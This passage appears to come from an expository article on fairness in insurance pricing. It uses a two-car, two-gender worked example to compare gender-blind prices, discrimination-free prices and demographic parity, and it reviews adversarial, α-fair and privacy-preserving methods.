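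| | Share of customers | Expected cost | Gender-blind price | Discrimination-free price | Price under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, car A | 40% | 600 | 560 | 500 | 450 |
| Woman, car A | 10% | 400 | 560 | 500 | 450 |
| Man, car B | 10% | 500 | 340 | 400 | 450 |
| Woman, car B | 40% | 300 | 340 | 400 | 450 |
| Average man | 50% | 580 | 516 | 480 | 450 |
| Average woman | 50% | 320 | 384 | 420 | 450 |

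The gender-blind price for each car is the average cost of its drivers. This price differs by 220 euros between the cars, but only 100 euros comes from the car itself. The other 120 euros (0.6 × 200) are the proxy effect, because the share of men is 60 percentage points higher among drivers of car A.

The discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues removes those 120 euros. It starts from the expected cost μ(x, s) for each car and gender, and averages over gender with the same weights for every car:

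μ*(x) = Σₛ μ(x, s) · P*(S = s).

The weights P* are usually the shares of men and women in the whole portfolio. Here they are one half each, which gives 500 euros for car A and 400 for car B. Men still pay 60 euros more than women on average, because more of them drive car A.

Demographic parity does not allow even that. If the two cars had different insurance prices, 80 per cent of one sex and 20 per cent of the other would pay the higher one. Insurance must therefore cost the same for both cars, and a price of 450 euros covers the claims. This price removes the car's own effect as well as the effect of gender.

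Parity also makes women subsidise men. The average woman pays 130 euros more than she costs to insure, compared with 100 euros under the discrimination-free price and 64 under the gender-blind one. Yet the minority of women who drive car A do best under parity, because their price falls from 560 euros to 450.

### Proxy discrimination and differences between groups

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. One is proxy discrimination, in which the price of insuring a car partly reflects a guess about who drives it. The other is that men and women pay different prices.

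One test for proxy discrimination is to change only the association between gender and the permitted variables. The numbers of men, women and cars stay the same, and so does the expected cost of each type of driver. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if its prices do not change.

Suppose the proportions in the example are reversed, so that 20 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women drive car A. The gender-blind price becomes 440 euros for car A and 460 for car B. Car A is now cheaper to insure, although it costs the insurer more than car B for both men and women. The discrimination-free prices are still 500 and 400 euros.

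But the gap between men and women has grown. Under the gender-blind prices, men pay 456 euros on average and women 444. Under the discrimination-free prices, men pay 420 and women 480, even though men still cost the insurer 140 euros more. In the gender-blind prices, the proxy effect more than offset the difference created by the choice of car.

Parity does not rule out proxy discrimination either. Lindholm and colleagues prove this with two permitted variables, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D. All three are normally distributed around zero, with equal variances and equal positive correlations, and the expected cost is 2X₁ − 3D. (A constant could make the costs positive.) The best estimate of D from the permitted variables is (X₁ + X₂)/3, so the best price without D is

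2X₁ − (X₁ + X₂) = X₁ − X₂.

This price is independent of D because X₁ and X₂ are equally correlated with D and their effects cancel, so the price satisfies parity. Yet X₂ has no effect on the cost once X₁ and D are known. It enters the price only because it helps to predict D. The discrimination-free price is 2X₁.

The price X₁ − X₂ would incur no adversarial penalty at any value of λ, because its maximal correlation with D is zero. Adversarial training can even create such prices. When the joint model of Grari, Charpentier and colleagues uses one car variable to offset the information about gender in another, the correction depends on how gender and those variables are related in that portfolio. Under the definition of Lindholm and colleagues, this is proxy discrimination, although the joint model needs the correction to reach parity while keeping its predictions accurate.

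The discrimination-free price has its own difficulty, because the remaining 100 euros might reflect mileage or some other habit that the insurer has not recorded, rather than the car. Lindholm and colleagues make no causal assumptions, partly because insurers can never observe everything that matters, such as a driver's state of mind. Participants at a workshop in Copenhagen could not agree on how far the formula relies on causality, according to *Fairness*, a report on the workshop by Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024). Côté, Côté and Charpentier took up the problem in 2025 with a causal framework that, as *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* describes it, classifies pricing methods by the type of fairness they enforce.

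### Should insurers aim for parity?

Parity has the advantage that anyone with a list of prices and genders can check it. They don't have to estimate what it would cost to insure a woman in a car that few women drive, or decide which differences between customers justify different prices.

There is also a social argument. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues observe that compulsory insurance is closer to a social good than to an ordinary product, and that subsidies between groups are normal in social insurance. They add that, because of historical inequality, race or gender can influence nearly everything else about a person's life. If A and B were neighbourhoods and past discrimination had limited where people could live, charging an extra 100 euros for neighbourhood A would be harder to defend than charging it for a car.

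Lindholm and colleagues accept part of this. They give the example of night-time driving, which may predict accidents but can also be part of how a racial group lives and works. They recommend that insurers monitor differences between groups but do not consider parity a reasonable general requirement for insurance portfolios.

One of their reasons is that parity depends on who is insured. If half of the men and half of the women drove car A, prices of 500 and 400 euros would satisfy parity. Two insurers with identical costs for each type of driver might have to price the same car differently, which would be hard to explain to customers and perhaps impossible to regulate.

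Another problem is that parity subsidizes whichever group costs more, whether or not that group is disadvantaged. In the two-car example, that group is men. In a health insurance example by Lindholm and colleagues, women between 20 and 40 have higher costs because of pregnancy, so parity can help women. Anyone who wants to use parity to protect a disadvantaged group therefore has to know the costs before recommending it.

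Some methods reach parity by adjusting for gender directly. Lindholm and colleagues tested one that shifts the ages of men and women until both groups have the same age distribution. The women were 35 on average and the men 45, so one version treated a woman of 35 and a man of 45 as 40. Its mean squared error was 163, compared with 197 for the gender-blind price. When the researchers made the women older than the men instead, the method's error rose to 291. In both cases a man and a woman of the same age paid different prices, which is direct discrimination. The adversarial method avoids this because the finished model never receives the customer's gender.

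### Does the fairness weight settle the dispute?

Grari, Charpentier and colleagues let the user choose both λ and the definition of fairness, so an insurer can stop well short of full parity. Lindholm and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as a way for companies to reduce some of the differences between groups.

But weakening the parity penalty with a smaller λ does not produce the discrimination-free price. In the two-car example, suppose that the pricing error is the mean squared error. The maximal correlation between price and gender ignores the size of price gaps, so it stays at 0.6 as long as the two prices differ. Moving the prices from 560 and 340 towards 450 therefore increases the error without reducing the penalty, which disappears only when the prices are equal. The best solution is 560 and 340 when λ is below about 20,200 and 450 for everyone when it is above, so no value of λ gives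 the discrimination-free prices of 500 and 400.

A model with many variables can combine them in more ways, so λ has a more gradual effect. But λ still trades accuracy against dependence on gender, and does not separate the car's own effect from the guess about its driver's gender. Equalized odds would not help in this example. Among customers without a claim, most drivers of car A are still men, so different prices for the two cars would again violate the condition.

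*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) also proposes a fairness setting that can be adjusted between two extremes. The setting, α, is the lowest permitted ratio between the premiums of customers who differ only in the sensitive attribute. At α = 0.8, a woman with car A would have to pay at least 80 per cent of what a man with car A pays. At α = 1 they pay the same, and the method gives the gender-blind prices of 560 and 340.

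So α does not help in choosing λ. Every price from the 2022 method satisfies α = 1, because the model does not use gender, and λ controls differences that α does not affect. The α-fair method also requires the drivers of each car to cover their own expected claims, which rules out the subsidy from car B to car A that parity depends on in the example.

Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the prediction error against α before choosing a value, because the curve depends heavily on the data. In their simulated data, the error had already doubled at α = 0.6, while in a health insurance dataset it barely changed up to 0.8. An insurer choosing λ has the same reason to plot the error against λ for its own portfolio.

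### What parity costs in accuracy

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compares several methods, none of them adversarial, on two motor portfolios, including the 2015 French data used to test the joint model. The French results with boosted decision trees are below. A ratio of 1 means that women and men pay the same on average.

| Method | Women's average premium relative to men's | Root mean squared error |
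|---|---|---|
| Gender included | 0.74 | 459.1 |
| Gender left out | 0.89 | 462.4 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0.88 | 461.3 |
| Other variables adjusted for gender | 0.95 | 465.8 |

The gap between the groups was about as wide under the discrimination-free price as under a price that leaves gender out, so removing the proxy effect did not equalise them on these data either.

The method with the smallest gap replaces each permitted variable with the part of it that gender does not predict. In the two-car example, a linear version would charge men 470 euros for car A and 370 for car B, and women 530 and 430. Men and women would each pay 450 euros on average, but a woman would pay 60 euros more than a man for the same car, although she costs the insurer 200 euros less. The insurer would need to know a new customer's gender to make this adjustment, even though Boonen and colleagues describe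 the resulting predictions as free of gender.

The errors in the table differ by only 1.5 per cent, but the prices behind them may differ much more, because most of the error in predicting claims is due to chance. If claims in the two-car example varied around their expected cost with a standard deviation of 460 euros, moving from the gender-blind prices to parity would remove every price difference in the portfolio, yet raise the root mean squared error by less than 3 per cent, from 467 to 480.

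Boonen and colleagues also scored each method on whether similar customers pay similar prices and whether a customer's price would change if only their gender were different. No method did best on every measure. They therefore trained a network to combine two of the methods, and used a search algorithm to find combinations that could not be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. To pick one, they gave accuracy and two of the fairness measures a weight of 30 per cent each, and the last measure 10 per cent. The insurer or regulator still has to choose these weights, just as it has to choose λ.

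*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* groups the 2022 paper with penalised neural networks. It warns that enforcing parity can reduce accuracy in a related adversarial method, but gives no measurements to support this. Its case study applies the discrimination-free formula to long-term care insurance, using American survey data with race as the sensitive attribute. Leaving race out of the model narrowed the gap between racial groups, and the formula narrowed it further but did not close it.

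### Does a fair model collect enough premium?

An insurer might worry that a fairness penalty pulls prices below the level needed to pay claims. For many models trained with the 2022 method it does not, as a short derivation from the definitions shows:

1. A GLM has an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers all prices together. Changing it turns each old price into exactly one new price, and different prices stay different.
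2. Maximal correlation already considers every transformation of the price, so a one-to-one change leaves it the same.
3. The penalty therefore does not depend on the intercept, and training can set the intercept to minimise the pricing error alone.
4. If the model has a canonical link, such as the logarithm for Poisson claim counts, the pricing error is lowest when Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ) = 0. Predicted claims then add up to actual claims in the training data, whatever the value of λ.

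The result is exact only for the true maximal correlation. A neural adversary of limited size may give an estimate that changes with the price level, so the balance may be slightly off. The usual model for claim costs, a gamma distribution with a logarithmic link, does not use the canonical link, so it need not balance. In both cases the insurer can multiply all prices by the same factor after training, and this again leaves the maximal correlation unchanged.

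Under parity, premiums match costs in total but not within each group. Without a penalty, a canonical GLM that includes the car as a category also matches premiums to costs for each car. Under parity, drivers of car A pay 450 euros and cost 560, and correcting this would bring back the difference between men and women.

Discrimination-free prices can fail to match even the total cost. They match it in the two-car example because men cost 200 euros more than women with either car. If a man with car A cost 700 euros instead of 600, the average cost would be 490 euros, but the discrimination-free prices of 550 and 400 would average only 475. Lindholm and colleagues identified this bias in their original paper and proposed corrections. In their later health insurance example, the uncorrected prices fell about 4 per cent short of the total cost.

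Both kinds of fair price are also open to adverse selection. If a competitor with gender-blind prices took all the drivers of car B, an insurer that charged parity prices would lose 110 euros on each remaining customer, and one that charged discrimination-free prices would lose 60. Boonen and colleagues examined which customers fairer models would attract, though they did not model competition itself. Their GLMs tended to attract lower risks than gender-blind pricing did, while their boosted trees tended to attract higher risks.

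The final price can also differ by gender even when the pure premium does not. Suppose that the pure premium is 450 euros for everyone, but drivers of car A compare fewer offers, so the insurer charges them 500. Men, who drive car A more often, then pay 490 euros on average and women 460. Grari and Detyniecki took up this problem in a follow-up paper, *OptiGrad* (2024), which applies the adversary to the final price while maximising profit and keeping up the share of customers who accept their quote. In their experiment with conventional price optimisation, pursuing a higher acceptance rate increased bias. They report that their own method raised the profit margin at the same acceptance rate and made prices fairer.

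### Who can see the sensitive attribute?

The discrimination-free formula, like the adversary, requires data on the sensitive attribute of past customers. This is awkward in Europe, where, according to Boonen and colleagues, many insurers have stopped collecting gender because of the ban on gender-based prices.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes a method in which the insurer never sees the sensitive attribute. A trusted third party holds a version of it with random errors added to protect individual customers. The insurer sends the third party the claims and the permitted variables, and the third party estimates the discrimination-free price. The method covers both known and unknown error rates.

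Ignoring errors in the recorded genders would bring back part of the proxy effect. If 10 per cent of the genders in the two-car example were wrong, drivers of car A recorded as men would cost 595 euros on average, and those recorded as women 462. The formula would give 528 euros for car A and 372 for car B, nearly halfway back to the gender-blind prices. If the third party knows the error rate, it can solve for the true averages of 600 euros for men and 400 for women.

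Parity is less sensitive to such errors. If they are purely random and affect fewer than half of the records, a price that is independent of the recorded gender is also independent of the true one. An adversary could therefore be trained on the noisy records, but the signal would be weaker. In the example, the maximal correlation between price and recorded gender is 0.48 instead of 0.6, so the insurer would need a λ 25 per cent higher to impose the same penalty.
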